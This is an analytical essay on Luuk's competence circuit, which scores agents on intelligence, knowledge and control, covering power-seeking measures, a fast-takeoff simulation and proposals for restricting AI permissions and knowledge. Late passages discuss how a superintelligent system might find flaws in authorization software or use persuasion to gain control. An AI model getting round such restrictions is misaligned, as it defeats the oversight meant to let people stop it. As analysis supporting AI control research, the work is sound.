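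The simplest case is a patient agent that can choose among *k* final outcomes, each lasting forever. Suppose the rewards for these outcomes are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The *k* rewards cut the line from 0 to 1 into *k* + 1 pieces with the same average length, so the highest reward is *k*/(*k* + 1) on average. The agent always takes the best outcome, so this average is its POWER.

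| Outcomes to choose from | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.99 |

An agent with no choice still has a POWER of 0.5, because its only outcome brings an average reward. Each additional option adds less POWER than the last. Going from 100 outcomes to 200 adds one bit of empowerment but only about 0.005 to POWER. The gain in POWER is so small partly because no reward here can exceed 1. If a few outcomes were worth a thousand times as much as the others, the hundredth option could still make a large difference.

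POWER also distinguishes the two travelers. If each stop brings a reward drawn in the same way, and we ignore discounting, the traveler who chooses her town and city separately collects an average of 1.33 from her best plan, while the traveler whose choice of town determines her city collects about 1.23.

With these evenly spread rewards, however, the clerk at the dam still scores higher than the engineer. His 5,000 colors give him a POWER of 0.9998, while her two outcomes, gate open or gate closed, give her 0.67. The ranking reverses if the rewards depend only on whether the valley floods, because the clerk then has no influence on his reward and drops to 0.5, while the engineer stays at 0.67. POWER can therefore give a decisive action its proper weight, but only after someone has specified which outcomes matter. This fits Luuk's condition that a score for control holds only for a fixed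 class of goals.

Turner and colleagues try to avoid relying on any particular choice of rewards. They take a set of rewards and consider every way of reassigning them among the states. Suppose the options at one state include a copy of all the options at another. For every assignment that gives the second state more POWER, swapping the rewards of matching states produces an assignment that gives the first state more. The state with more options therefore has more POWER under at least as many assignments as the other state does. This argument counts all assignments equally, including those in which the color of a letterhead matters as much as a flood. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments may be more likely than others in practice.

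### Holding knowledge and intelligence at their maximum

The V* in the formula is the value of the best possible policy, so POWER assumes that the agent knows how its environment works and always finds the best plan. Intelligence and knowledge are both at their maximum, and any difference in POWER between two positions comes from what the agent can do there. POWER therefore measures only control, but this assumption also leads to some strange results. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery.

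To deal with this, they replace the best possible policy with the best policy the agent knows about. Their example has five final outcomes and 10 to the power of ten billion actions. At the start, half of the actions take the agent left and the other half take it right. On the left, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, another leads to outcome 4, and all the rest lead to outcome 5. An agent that explores by trial and error will soon learn to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but will almost never find outcomes 3 and 4.

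If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets 1/2 on average. An agent that knows how to reach three of the five outcomes gets 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five gets 5/6. The available actions are the same in each case, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.83 comes entirely from knowing what they do. Knowledge also changes which position is better. A fully informed agent does better on the right, where it can choose among three outcomes. The partly informed agent does better on the left, because it can reach both outcomes there but only one on the right.

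Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a similar effect with an interface that someone has rewired. Before the rewiring, a person who pursues either of two goals attains it 90% of the time. Afterwards, her actions toward one goal bring about the other, so she never succeeds if she carries on as before. They use the example to show that an observer can learn the same amount about her goal from the outcomes before and after the rewiring (0.9 bits), so this quantity can't be used to measure success. The example also separates control from knowledge. If the rewiring only swapped the two controls, she has lost no actions, and she can succeed 90% of the time again once she finds out about the swap.

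Empowerment is similarly idealized, because it is calculated for the choice of actions that sends the most information through the channel. Salge and colleagues note that an agent's own estimate of its empowerment depends on how good its model of the world is. Both measures therefore give an upper limit on what the actions could achieve, and the agent's knowledge and intelligence determine how close it can get to that limit.

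### Intelligence and techne

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) instead distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artifacts. In their view, human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved considerably. A modern surgeon is probably no more intelligent than a Roman one, but she has anesthetics, antibiotics and scanners.

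Techne is broader than control. A crane adds actions, a printed table of logarithms adds knowledge, and a microscope mainly lets its owner find things out. People also need to know how to use artifacts. In Luuk's terms, better techne means more of both control and knowledge, so we can't determine from the history of technology how much each contributed.

If most human progress came from techne, a machine that surpassed people in intelligence alone would not automatically surpass them in what they can get done. It would also need access to the tools, or the means to build them. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, goes further and argues that improving our general ability to solve problems means improving the whole economy, so whether intelligence can "explode" basically depends on whether the economy can. He accepted that economic growth had accelerated sharply in the past,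 but thought that recent trends in growth and computer hardware gave some reason to doubt an explosion. That evidence is now several years old, and the argument would need current figures.

Jebari and Lundborg also predict a slow transition. They argue that people differ more in techne than in intelligence, so machines will probably overtake human techne over a prolonged period rather than in an explosion. They conclude that human organizations could control AI. A wider range gives machines further to go between the least and the best equipped people, but the time this takes also depends on how fast machines move through the range, which can't be inferred from the variation among people. A slow transition is much more plausible where the tools are factories or laboratories than where they are software, which someone can give a machine access to in an afternoon.

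More fundamentally, the historical argument doesn't show what would happen if intelligence increased. It relies on human intelligence having stayed roughly constant since 1500, which would mean that intelligence can't explain why people achieve more now. The comparison between people and chimpanzees is more relevant, though the two differ in many other ways. Francois Chollet complains that some people treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural abilities to shape the environment. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) responds that this describes a human well from a chimpanzee's perspective.

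MIRI adds that people in 2017 solved problems in ways that people in 1517 wouldn't have recognized as solutions even if someone had described them in advance, because the methods relied on laws of nature not yet known. This second example supports Jebari and Lundborg, since people in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017. The two comparisons suggest that techne explains most of the difference between the centuries, and that building up techne requires a certain level of intelligence.

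### What tools and software add

Tools for language models also affect more than one factor. Permission to read a company's files adds knowledge, and permission to send emails adds actions. A tool that runs code can add both, because the model can use it to change files and to work out things it didn't know. So if a model scores higher with tools than without them, that doesn't by itself show that it lacked control rather than knowledge.

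The ARC-AGI-3 games provide a cleaner comparison, because the player has the same actions available whatever software surrounds the model. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored about 36 percentage points higher when the software preserved the model's reasoning between moves. Much of that reasoning is knowledge in Luuk's sense, such as rules of the game that the model had already worked out and tested. Some of it may be half-finished plans, which don't fit easily under intelligence, knowledge or control.

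One harness made Claude Opus 4.6 nearly perfect at one game but didn't help it at all with another. The harness probably supplied procedures for particular games, which also count as knowledge. If it had improved the model's memory or reasoning in general, it should have helped at least a little with the other game.

To measure the effect of control alone, a tester would have to change what a model can do without changing what it can find out. For example, the tester could give the model the same files twice, first to read only and then with permission to edit them. Even this would not completely separate control from knowledge, because acting is one of the main ways to learn. A model that can edit a program can also run it, see it fail and find out why. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player learns what the keys do by pressing them, so taking away a key would also take away whatever the player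 could have learned by pressing it.

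## The competence circuit: one formula for the three factors

Luuk combines intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) in a formula that he calls the competence circuit:

competence = IKC + KC + C

Each term stands for one way an agent can affect the world. IKC covers discoveries the agent makes and acts on. KC covers procedures it already knows and can carry out. C alone covers the effects an agent has simply because it is in a position to act, with or without understanding. When a courier works out a new route round a closed road, her success belongs to IKC. When she follows her usual route, it belongs to KC. If she leans on the wrong doorbell and wakes the whole building, that effect belongs to C.

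### From four axioms to a formula

Luuk starts from four assumptions, which he calls axioms:

- Knowledge mediates the impact of intelligence. With control fixed, extra intelligence helps only as far as the agent's relevant knowledge allows.
- Control mediates the impact of knowledge. An agent that can neither act nor communicate has almost no effect on the outside world, however much it knows.
- Control can have a large impact without deep understanding.
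- Procedures can substitute for intelligence. With good enough recipes or checklists, and the control to follow them, an agent of low intelligence can produce results reliably.

The axioms about mediation require intelligence to contribute nothing when either knowledge or control is zero, and a product is the simplest expression that does this. The other two axioms require some competence to remain when intelligence is zero, so the formula adds KC and C. The paper acknowledges that any steadily increasing function with the same zeros would also work.

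He also compares the circuit with economic models in which the scarcest essential input limits output. The comparison is loose because the circuit multiplies the factors instead of taking the smallest, so raising a plentiful factor still helps a little as long as no factor is at zero. With I = 0.9, K = 0.2 and C = 0.9, raising intelligence to 1 increases the product from 0.162 to 0.18, while the smallest score stays at 0.2.

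All three scores run from 0 to 1, so competence runs from 0 to 3. At I = 1, more intelligence would make no material difference in the setting. At C = 1, the agent has as much control as physics and the relevant institutions permit. At K = 1, it knows enough to make full use of whatever control it has.

Luuk presents the formula as an "accounting device", not a calibrated law. He says it distinguishes the pathways and helps people decide whether to limit intelligence, knowledge or control in a given situation. A list would be enough to distinguish the pathways, but deciding which factor to limit requires some estimate of how much each one matters.

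### Three agents

Invented scores for three agents show how the formula works. The first is a brilliant newcomer who knows almost nothing about the job, the second is a clerk of modest intelligence with an excellent manual, and the third is a novice who is in charge of everything.

| Agent | I | K | C | IKC | KC | C term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant newcomer | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
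| Clerk with a manual | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| Powerful novice | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

The novice scores highest, and almost all of his score comes from the C term. This ranking is reasonable for a measure of impact, but it is far too generous to him for a measure of the ability to achieve goals, as with the ruler whose orders cause a famine. Without the C term, the clerk scores highest with 0.54, against 0.12 for the novice and 0.10 for the newcomer, which seems much closer to what people mean by competence.

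### Which factor matters most

The marginal effect of a factor is the rate at which the total rises when that factor increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In the competence circuit, the marginal effects are:

- KC for intelligence
- C(1 + I) for knowledge
- 1 + K + IK for control

For the clerk, 0.1 more intelligence adds 0.045 to the total, 0.1 more knowledge adds 0.06, and 0.1 more control adds 0.208.

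Intelligence can never have the largest marginal effect. Its effect is KC, which is at most 1, while the effect of control is at least 1 and exceeds 1 whenever K is above zero. This follows from the form of the equation and the equal weights on its terms, so it is not a finding about intelligence. The axioms do not fix the weights. If IKC had three times the weight of each of the other terms, the marginal effects for an agent with I = 0 and K = C = 1 would be 3 for intelligence, 2 for control and 1 for knowledge. All four axioms would still hold.

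Luuk describes the circuit as a hierarchy in which control comes before knowledge and knowledge before intelligence. Their marginal effects don't always follow this order, even with equal weights. At I = C = 1 and K = 0, knowledge has a marginal effect of 2 and control only 1. Control is already at its maximum there, but knowledge can also have the larger effect at less extreme scores. With I = C = 0.9 and K = 0.1, the effects are 1.71 for knowledge and 1.19 for control. Knowledge has the larger effect whenever C − K is greater than 1/(1 + I), which happens when an intelligent agent has much more control than knowledge. If every combination of scores were equally likely, about 6% of them would meet this condition.

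The hierarchy does hold for which factors can block others. An agent needs control to benefit from knowledge or intelligence, and it needs knowledge to benefit from intelligence, though without knowledge it can still have an impact through control. The hierarchy also holds for percentage increases. Because C multiplies everything else, a 10% increase in control always raises the total by 10%, while a 10% increase in knowledge always raises it by less than that, and a 10% increase in intelligence raises it by at most about 3.3%.

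All these calculations change one score while keeping the others fixed. This is hard to do with K and C because K = 1 means enough knowledge for the control *available*. For example, an operator in a factory with ten machines may use five of them and knows how to run four of those five. C is the share of the ten machines that she may use and K is the share of those that she knows how to run, so C = 0.5, K = 0.8 and KC = 0.4. If she gains access to the other five, which she can't run, C rises to 1 but K falls to 0.4, so KC is still 0.4. Each new machine adds 0.1 to the C term and nothing to KC or IKC. If she instead learns to run the fifth of her original machines, KC rises by 0.1 and IKC by 0.1 × I. Per machine, then, knowledge matters more than control for any operator who has some intelligence and a machine still to learn.

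### A test with eight switches

The marginal effect of intelligence is KC, so in the formula knowledge always makes intelligence more valuable. Economists call two things *complements* if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and *substitutes* if it makes the other less valuable. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) applies these terms to information. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a glance at the clouds are substitutes, since each is probably worth less once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is much more likely when the two are close together, and the commuter needs both numbers to know whether they are.

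Intelligence and knowledge can also substitute for each other, as a puzzle shows. Exactly one of eight switches starts a pump, and an agent has three tests to find it. In each test, the agent turns on any set of switches within its reach, sees whether the pump runs, and turns them off again. It succeeds if it becomes certain which switch is the right one, including by elimination. A less intelligent agent tries one switch at a time. A more intelligent agent, with the same knowledge and the same permitted actions, works out that it can turn on half of the remaining candidates at once.

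| Situation | One at a time | Halving | Gain from halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight within reach | 3/8 | 1 | 5/8 |
| All eight within reach, and the agent knows which four include the right one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only four random switches within reach | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

With all eight switches within reach, the plodder succeeds only if the right switch is among the three it tries. The clever agent halves the candidates with each test, from eight to four, then two, then one. If somebody tells both agents which four switches include the right one, the plodder can try three of them and infer the fourth if those fail, so cleverness no longer gives an advantage. When only four random switches are within reach, the clever agent turns on all four. Half the time the pump starts, and two more tests identify the switch. Otherwise the right switch is out of reach, and the agent can't identify it.

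Wider reach increases the gain from halving, from 1/8 to 5/8, so control and intelligence are complements here, as in the formula. But the hint reduces that gain from 5/8 to zero, whereas the formula implies that knowledge should increase it.

The result reverses if the agents have only two tests. Without the hint, the plodder succeeds 2/8 of the time. The clever agent does best by testing a pair of switches first, then one of the pair if the pump starts or a third switch if it doesn't, which gives it a 3/8 chance. With the hint, the plodder succeeds half the time and the clever agent always does, so the hint raises the value of intelligence from 1/8 to 1/2. In this puzzle, knowledge helps the clever agent more when neither agent can reliably succeed without it, and helps the plodder more when the clever agent can.

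Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, find a similar reversal with two sources of information. In their example, an agent chooses among three actions, each suited to a different state of the world. One source helps it recognize state 1, and the other state 2. When the agent thinks states 1 and 2 are equally likely and state 3 is improbable, consulting the source about state 1 reduces the value of the other source from 2.5 to about 0.09, because both bear on the same choice. When the agent is fairly confident of state 3, the source about state 1 is worthless by itself because neither of its answers would change the agent's action, but consulting it still raises the value of the other source by a quarter. If the answer makes state 1 less likely, most of the remaining doubt is between states 2 and 3, which the other source helps to tell apart. Shah and colleagues prove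 that consulting one source can reduce the value of another only if some answer from the first would change the agent's decision.

Luuk writes that intelligence is "largely redundant" in a case where knowledge is nearly sufficient from the start. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from his formula, where intelligence has its greatest effect when K = 1. The KC term gives an unintelligent agent with a good manual a decent score, but the manual never reduces how much more intelligence would add to the score.

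A different formula also satisfies the four axioms. If we replace IKC with IK(1 − K)C, intelligence is useless to an agent that knows nothing and to one that already knows everything it needs, and is most useful in between. The total still never falls as knowledge increases. There is no more evidence for this version than for the original, but it shows that the axioms don't determine whether knowledge and intelligence are complements.

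Halving also requires the ability to turn on more than one switch at a time, which is a form of control. If a safety lock allows only one switch to be on at a time, both agents succeed 3/8 of the time. If the clever agent had learned halving from a manual, its success would count as knowledge rather than intelligence.

The puzzle also bears on one of Luuk's replies to critics. In his simulations, each test accepts or rejects a single hypothesis, and he argues that more informative experiments would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor. That is wrong wherever an agent can test hypotheses in groups. With eight switches and no limit on tests, trying one at a time takes 4.4 tests on average, while testing half the remaining switches at a time takes 3. With 1,024 switches, the figures are about 512 and 10, and the ratio keeps growing with the number of switches. His reply is more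 plausible when hypotheses can't be grouped, as when a doctor can't give a patient a hundred drugs at once to find out which one works.

### Whether the scores can be multiplied

Multiplying scores makes sense only if their scale carries enough information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes several types of scale. An *ordinal* scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, gives only an order. An *interval* scale, such as Celsius, also has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. A *ratio* scale, such as length in meters, has equal steps and a true zero, so a 2-meter rod is twice as long as a 1-meter rod.

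Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, call a statement meaningful only if its truth doesn't depend on which of several equally legitimate scales is used. They consider IQ at best an ordinal index of intelligence. By this standard, the ranking of the clerk and the novice isn't meaningful unless someone can justify the exact scores. The novice ranks higher only because the clerk's control is 0.5. If it were above 0.54, the clerk would rank higher, and Luuk's definitions don't determine whether access to half the rooms in a building is worth 0.5 or 0.6.

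Psychologists met the same problem in theories of work motivation, which multiply how much a person values an outcome by how strongly they expect effort to bring it about. *Implications of a Measurement Problem for Expectancy Theory Research* (1973) shows that moving the arbitrary zero points of the two scales can greatly change how well their product correlates with motivation or effort. Having no available actions is a fairly natural zero for control, but intelligence has at least two candidates. Suppose a random guess passes a test 10% of the time, and an agent's guesses pass 20% of the time. If zero means never being right, the agent's intelligence score is 0.2. If zero means doing no better than chance, the score is (0.2 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.11, which nearly halves IKC.

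With ordinal scores, even the difference between multiplying and adding can disappear. Suppose knowledge and control can each be 1 or 2. Their product is 1, 2, 2 or 4, so extra knowledge adds more when control is high. Relabeling those results as 0, 1, 1 and 2 keeps their order, but extra knowledge now always adds the same amount. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states that a suitable rescaling can remove any interaction whose lines don't cross on a graph.

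Zero effects are an exception. If knowing more makes no difference to an agent without control but helps an agent with control, no order-preserving rescaling can make those two effects equal. So the claim that a lack of control can stop knowledge from helping holds even on an ordinal scale. The finding that the hint made halving useless also holds, because both agents succeeded every time once they had the hint. Claims about how much one factor amplifies another need more than an ordinal scale.

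A sum also lets strength in one factor make up for weakness in another, whereas in a product a score near zero ruins the result. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018) tested management researchers' long-held assumption that ability and motivation multiply in this way. They pooled data on thousands of people and found that adding the two accounted for about 91% of the explained variance in job performance, and their interaction for only about 9%. Motivation isn't one of Luuk's factors, and the result provides little evidence about what happens at zero, because few people who hold a job have no ability or no motivation at all. It does show that a product can seem obvious and still explain little more than a sum over the range of scores people actually have.

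One possible remedy is conjoint measurement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with gases. One can construct scales for both temperature and pressure by observing how they jointly affect a gas's volume, if the volumes meet certain conditions. An evaluator could similarly test agents at many combinations of knowledge and control, record only which agents did better, and check whether any consistent pair of scales fits the results. This would take a lot of work, but it would replace invented scores with measured ones.

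### What the formula leaves out

Perception, speed and memory have no clear place in the circuit, although all three affect success with the eight switches. A plodder that works twice as fast can run six tests instead of three, which raises its chance from 3/8 to 3/4. With three tests, a plodder that forgets which switches it has tried and picks at random each time succeeds in only about 33% of cases. One that can't tell whether the pump is running never succeeds. Luuk holds computing resources fixed, so the formula can't be used to answer Kralisch's question about doubling an agent's processing speed.

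Persuasion is harder to place. In a table of bottlenecks, Luuk labels social engineering, the manipulation of people into granting access, as IC. The formula has no IC term, and intelligence contributes nothing when K = 0. Elsewhere he treats persuasion as a way for intelligence to *increase* control, which fits the formula better. A con artist who starts with only a telephone gains control by talking a receptionist into handing over a key, though he also needs some knowledge of receptionists. Luuk responds to the objection about persuasion by arguing that well-designed institutions don't let a single conversation transfer decisive authority. They divide duties between people and confirm requests through a separate channel. This is a reasonable answer about how far a manipulator will get in a well-run organization, but it doesn't explain where persuasion belongs in the formula.

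Over time, intelligence can raise both of the other factors. Two new employees each start with K = 0.1 and C = 0.5, one with an intelligence of 1 and the other with 0.2. Their totals on the first day are 0.60 and 0.56. If the quick one has reached K = 0.6 after a month and the slow one K = 0.2, their totals are 1.10 and 0.62. The gap has grown from 0.04 to 0.48, and most of it is due to intelligence, though the formula credits much of it to knowledge. The full effect of a small increase in intelligence is

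KC + C(1 + I) × (the resulting change in K per unit of I) + (1 + K + IK) × (the resulting change in C per unit of I)

The marginal effect KC includes only the immediate part, which for a new and ignorant agent may be the smallest.

Luuk acknowledges that his sum can't express order in time. He treats competence as depending only on the present values of I, K and C, and describes separately how intelligence might lead to new knowledge and then to control. He thinks gaining new knowledge is slow wherever it requires physical experiments, though it can be fast in purely digital settings. He also concedes that better instruments could make later experiments much faster, an effect his simulations don't include.

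Luuk has a separate argument for restricting control and knowledge before intelligence. If an AI system improves itself quickly, nobody can reduce its intelligence in time, so restrictions must already be in place. If it improves slowly, restrictions on control and knowledge have time to work. The first half of this argument is weak, because a developer can also limit intelligence in advance by not building the more capable system. Luuk answers that a less intelligent system is less useful and that someone else may build the stronger one. But restrictions on control also make a system less useful, and he admits that commercial pressure works against them. His better point is that limiting intelligence leaves KC and C unchanged. Whatever weights the formula gives its terms, a system of modest intelligence with the right instructions and passwords can still do a great deal of damage.

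## Tests of how the factors combine

Luuk built a computer simulation to examine how much intelligence speeds up an agent's progress when its knowledge and control are limited. He wanted to test the idea of a *fast takeoff*, in which an AI system becomes superintelligent and causes a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks. He argues that the system would have to know enough already or learn it fast, then quickly turn that knowledge into control over something dangerous and misuse that control. The simulation covers learning and gaining control, but not misuse.

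### A search through a hundred hypotheses

The simulated agent faces 100 hypotheses, each of which works like an on/off switch. The agent tests one by flipping the switch and checking whether a number called *fitness* goes up. If it does, the agent leaves the switch in its new position and counts the hypothesis as knowledge. If it doesn't, the agent puts the switch back and never tries that hypothesis again.

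Fitness comes from an *NK landscape*, a model that Stuart Kauffman used to study evolution. N is the number of switches, and K is the number of other switches that affect what each one contributes. (This K is unrelated to Luuk's knowledge score.) If K is 2, a switch's contribution depends on its own position and those of two others. That makes eight combinations, and the computer gives each a random value between 0 and 1. Fitness is the average of the 100 contributions. The higher K is, the more often flipping one switch changes what the others contribute.

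Real systems have such interactions too. The courier's bicycle gets worse if she fits only a larger chainring or only a longer chain, but it improves if she fits both. The simulated agent would try each part alone, see fitness fall and permanently reject both.

Luuk added four features to make the search more like research:

- The agent can't test some hypotheses until it has confirmed others.
- Useless hypotheses, which never change fitness, are mixed in with the real ones. There are up to nine of them for each real one.
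- Every test takes a fixed time, whoever runs it. It takes 1 unit in digital settings and 100 in physical ones.
- In some scenarios, ten of the hypotheses on which most others depend need authorization. Testing one of them then takes 20 times as long in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one.

Intelligence is the probability that the agent picks the available hypothesis with the largest gain, or with the largest gain per unit of time where there are delays. Otherwise, the agent picks at random. Luuk compared five levels of intelligence: 0.0009, 0.009, 0.1 (which he calls "regular"), 0.9 ("superintelligent") and 1. For each of six scenarios, he generated 100 random environments and ran all five agents in each, for a total of 3,000 runs. He recorded how long each agent took to make its last possible improvement.

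### The limit on the speed-up

Suppose a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would raise fitness. An agent with intelligence β picks the best of them with probability β. The rest of the time it guesses, and a guess succeeds with probability *r*. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

β + (1 − β)*r*

On average, the agent needs 1 divided by this chance tests to reach its next success. If tests take the same time for both agents, the more intelligent one is faster by a factor of

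[β₁ + (1 − β₁)*r*] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)*r*]

When 5% of the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 and the regular one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. They need 1.1 and 6.9 tests on average, so the superintelligent agent is about 6.2 times as fast. When half the hypotheses are productive, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55 and the speed-up is only about 1.7. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

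This ceiling doesn't depend on how hard the task is, as Luuk emphasizes, but it depends entirely on the two intelligence scores, which he chose. Nothing shows that an ordinary researcher picks the best available hypothesis 10% of the time. If the true figure were 1%, the ceiling would be 90. A second limit does depend on the task. An agent that guesses blindly succeeds with probability *r*, so no agent can be more than 1/*r* times as fast as a blind one. If 5% of hypotheses are productive, that limit is 20 times.

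### Results in the six scenarios

| Scenario | Known at start | Useless per real hypothesis | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with delays | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
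| Physical with delays | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

All the speed-ups are below 9, and they changed little when Luuk repeated the experiment with other random seeds. Two are well above 6.2, although Luuk estimates that about 5% of hypotheses succeed in those scenarios. They are higher because the formula keeps *r* fixed, whereas the agents use up the productive hypotheses as they go. Once only one or two remain among hundreds of useless ones, *r* is far below 5% and the speed-up is close to its ceiling. In the digital scenario, the superintelligent agent was 77 times as fast as the agent that nearly always guesses, and in the physical scenario it was 82 times as fast.

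The first two scenarios differ only in the useless hypotheses. Adding them raised the regular agent's search time from 22.0 to 97.8 units but hardly affected the superintelligent agent's. Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff, because intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, and in the physical world a hard search involves slow tests. The dilemma doesn't arise in the digital scenario, where the speed-up is 8.6 and the whole search takes only 10.5 units. Luuk accepts this exception, which is a large one because it covers breaking into networks and manipulating financial systems.

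Authorization delays cut the digital speed-up from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that delays affect more intelligent agents disproportionately, because those agents waste so little time otherwise. This is true in relative terms, since the superintelligent agent takes 4.9 times as long with delays and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long. But delays add more absolute time for the regular agent, about 56 units compared with 41 in the digital scenarios and 1,340 compared with 867 in the physical ones. A delayed digital test takes 19 extra units, so the added time is roughly equivalent to two delayed tests for the superintelligent agent and three for the regular one, probably because the regular agent also happens to run delayed tests that gain it nothing.

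Which comparison matters depends on the purpose of the delays. For defenders who need time to notice an attack and respond, the relevant figure is the 41 units they gain. The ratio matters more if the worry is how far an AI system will get ahead of the people competing with it.

### Assumptions that produce the results

Some of the results follow directly from how Luuk set up the simulation. Even a perfect picker needs 902 units in the physical scenario, against 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk describes this as a hard floor that intelligence can't lower, but he assumed that physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones and that intelligence can't shorten them. The simulation shows what would follow from these assumptions but gives no evidence that they are true.

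The agents also run one test at a time. When 5% of hypotheses are productive, a regular agent that ran fifteen tests at once would have about a 90% chance of at least one success per round, assuming its picks were independent. That matches the superintelligent agent running a single test. Luuk replies that running tests in parallel doesn't shorten any of them, and that many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He adds that running many tests at once takes permissions and resources, which are forms of control. If so, this is another case where control can substitute for intelligence, whereas in his formula more control always makes intelligence more valuable.

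Each test also settles only one hypothesis, so the simulated agents can't use the group testing that saved so much time in the eight-switch puzzle.

The simulation also assumes that intelligence affects only the order in which the agent tests its hypotheses. Agents at every level end with about the same fitness, so the simulation can't represent someone who discovers what others would never have found. The perfect picker was only 2 to 12% faster than the superintelligent agent, and Luuk takes this as a sign that more sophisticated thinking would add little. But the perfect picker looks only one step ahead, so like the other agents it would reject the chainring and the chain, which a decent mechanic would fit together.

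The evidence on knowledge is the weakest. Luuk writes that the scenarios with little initial knowledge took longer even for superintelligent agents, which he treats as support for restricting knowledge. But in the digital scenario, the superintelligent agent started with 10% knowledge and finished in 10.5 time units, sooner than when it started with 70% (12.2 and 13.1 units). The physical scenarios took much longer, mainly because their tests took longer. None of these scenarios changes initial knowledge alone.

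Agents also finish with different amounts of knowledge. A run ends when the agent has no real hypotheses left that it can test, and agents confirmed an average of only 9 to 12 in every scenario. An agent that starts with 10 confirmed hypotheses therefore ends with about 20, and one that starts with 70 ends with about 80. In a separate comparison where only the initial knowledge differed, Luuk did find that less knowledge meant a longer search, but he gives no figures, and the agents again ended at different levels of fitness.

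Luuk never calculates IKC + KC + C in the simulation, so the results test his reasoning about the factors and not the formula itself. Where they can be compared, they don't fit well. Intelligence made the least difference in the first scenario, where the agent already knew most of what there was to know, whereas the IKC term makes intelligence most valuable when knowledge is complete. If we set control to 1 where there are no delays, raising intelligence from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the formula's total by 32% when knowledge is 0.7 but by only 7% when it is 0.1. The speed-up was nevertheless larger in the digital scenario, with little knowledge, than in either scenario with a lot. (High knowledge alone didn't make intelligence redundant, though. The second scenario starts with just as much knowledge as the first, and its speed-up is 7.5.)

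### Which factor to limit

Luuk concludes that governments and developers should restrict what AI systems can do and know before they try to limit the systems' intelligence. He recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, requiring independent approval for dangerous actions and keeping dangerous know-how in separate compartments. For purely digital systems, he wants designers to put "physics in the loop", such as a physical key that someone has to turn, so that nothing decisive can happen at machine speed.

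Luuk's own results seem to favor limiting intelligence. In the digital scenario without delays, lowering intelligence from 0.9 to 0.1 extends the search from 10.5 units to 90.3, while adding delays extends it only to 51.5. In the physical scenario, the figures are 8,753 and 1,846, respectively. Luuk accepts that lower intelligence slows progress in every scenario, but he relies instead on arguments from outside the simulation, such as the point that an unintelligent system with the right instructions and passwords is still dangerous. The comparison also depends on how long he made the delays. If they were twice as long, they would probably slow the digital agent about as much as the loss of intelligence does. The simulation therefore doesn't show which factor to limit first.

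A more serious objection is that no simulated agent can get round an authorization delay, whereas a real one might find a flaw in the software that enforces it. If a sufficiently intelligent agent can always find such a flaw, restrictions on control will fail against the systems that people most need to restrict. Luuk concedes that safety based on control would then be futile, and that the only protection left would be a system that doesn't misuse its abilities. He replies that superintelligence doesn't guarantee that an agent can get round a restriction. The agent must find a flaw, get what it needs to exploit it and act before anyone responds, and how hard this is depends on the system. That seems right, but it means the case for restricting control depends on the security of the systems in question, which the simulation doesn't examine.

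### Ability and knowledge at work

In *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986) combined four studies covering 1,474 workers in total. They examined how general mental ability and job experience were related to job knowledge, performance on samples of the actual work, and supervisors' ratings.

They used *path analysis*, which assumes a causal order among the measures and estimates the strength of each link. The strength of an indirect effect is the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose an extra standard deviation of ability adds 0.5 standard deviations of job knowledge, and an extra standard deviation of knowledge adds 0.6 standard deviations of performance. The extra ability then adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 standard deviations of performance through knowledge, besides any direct effect.

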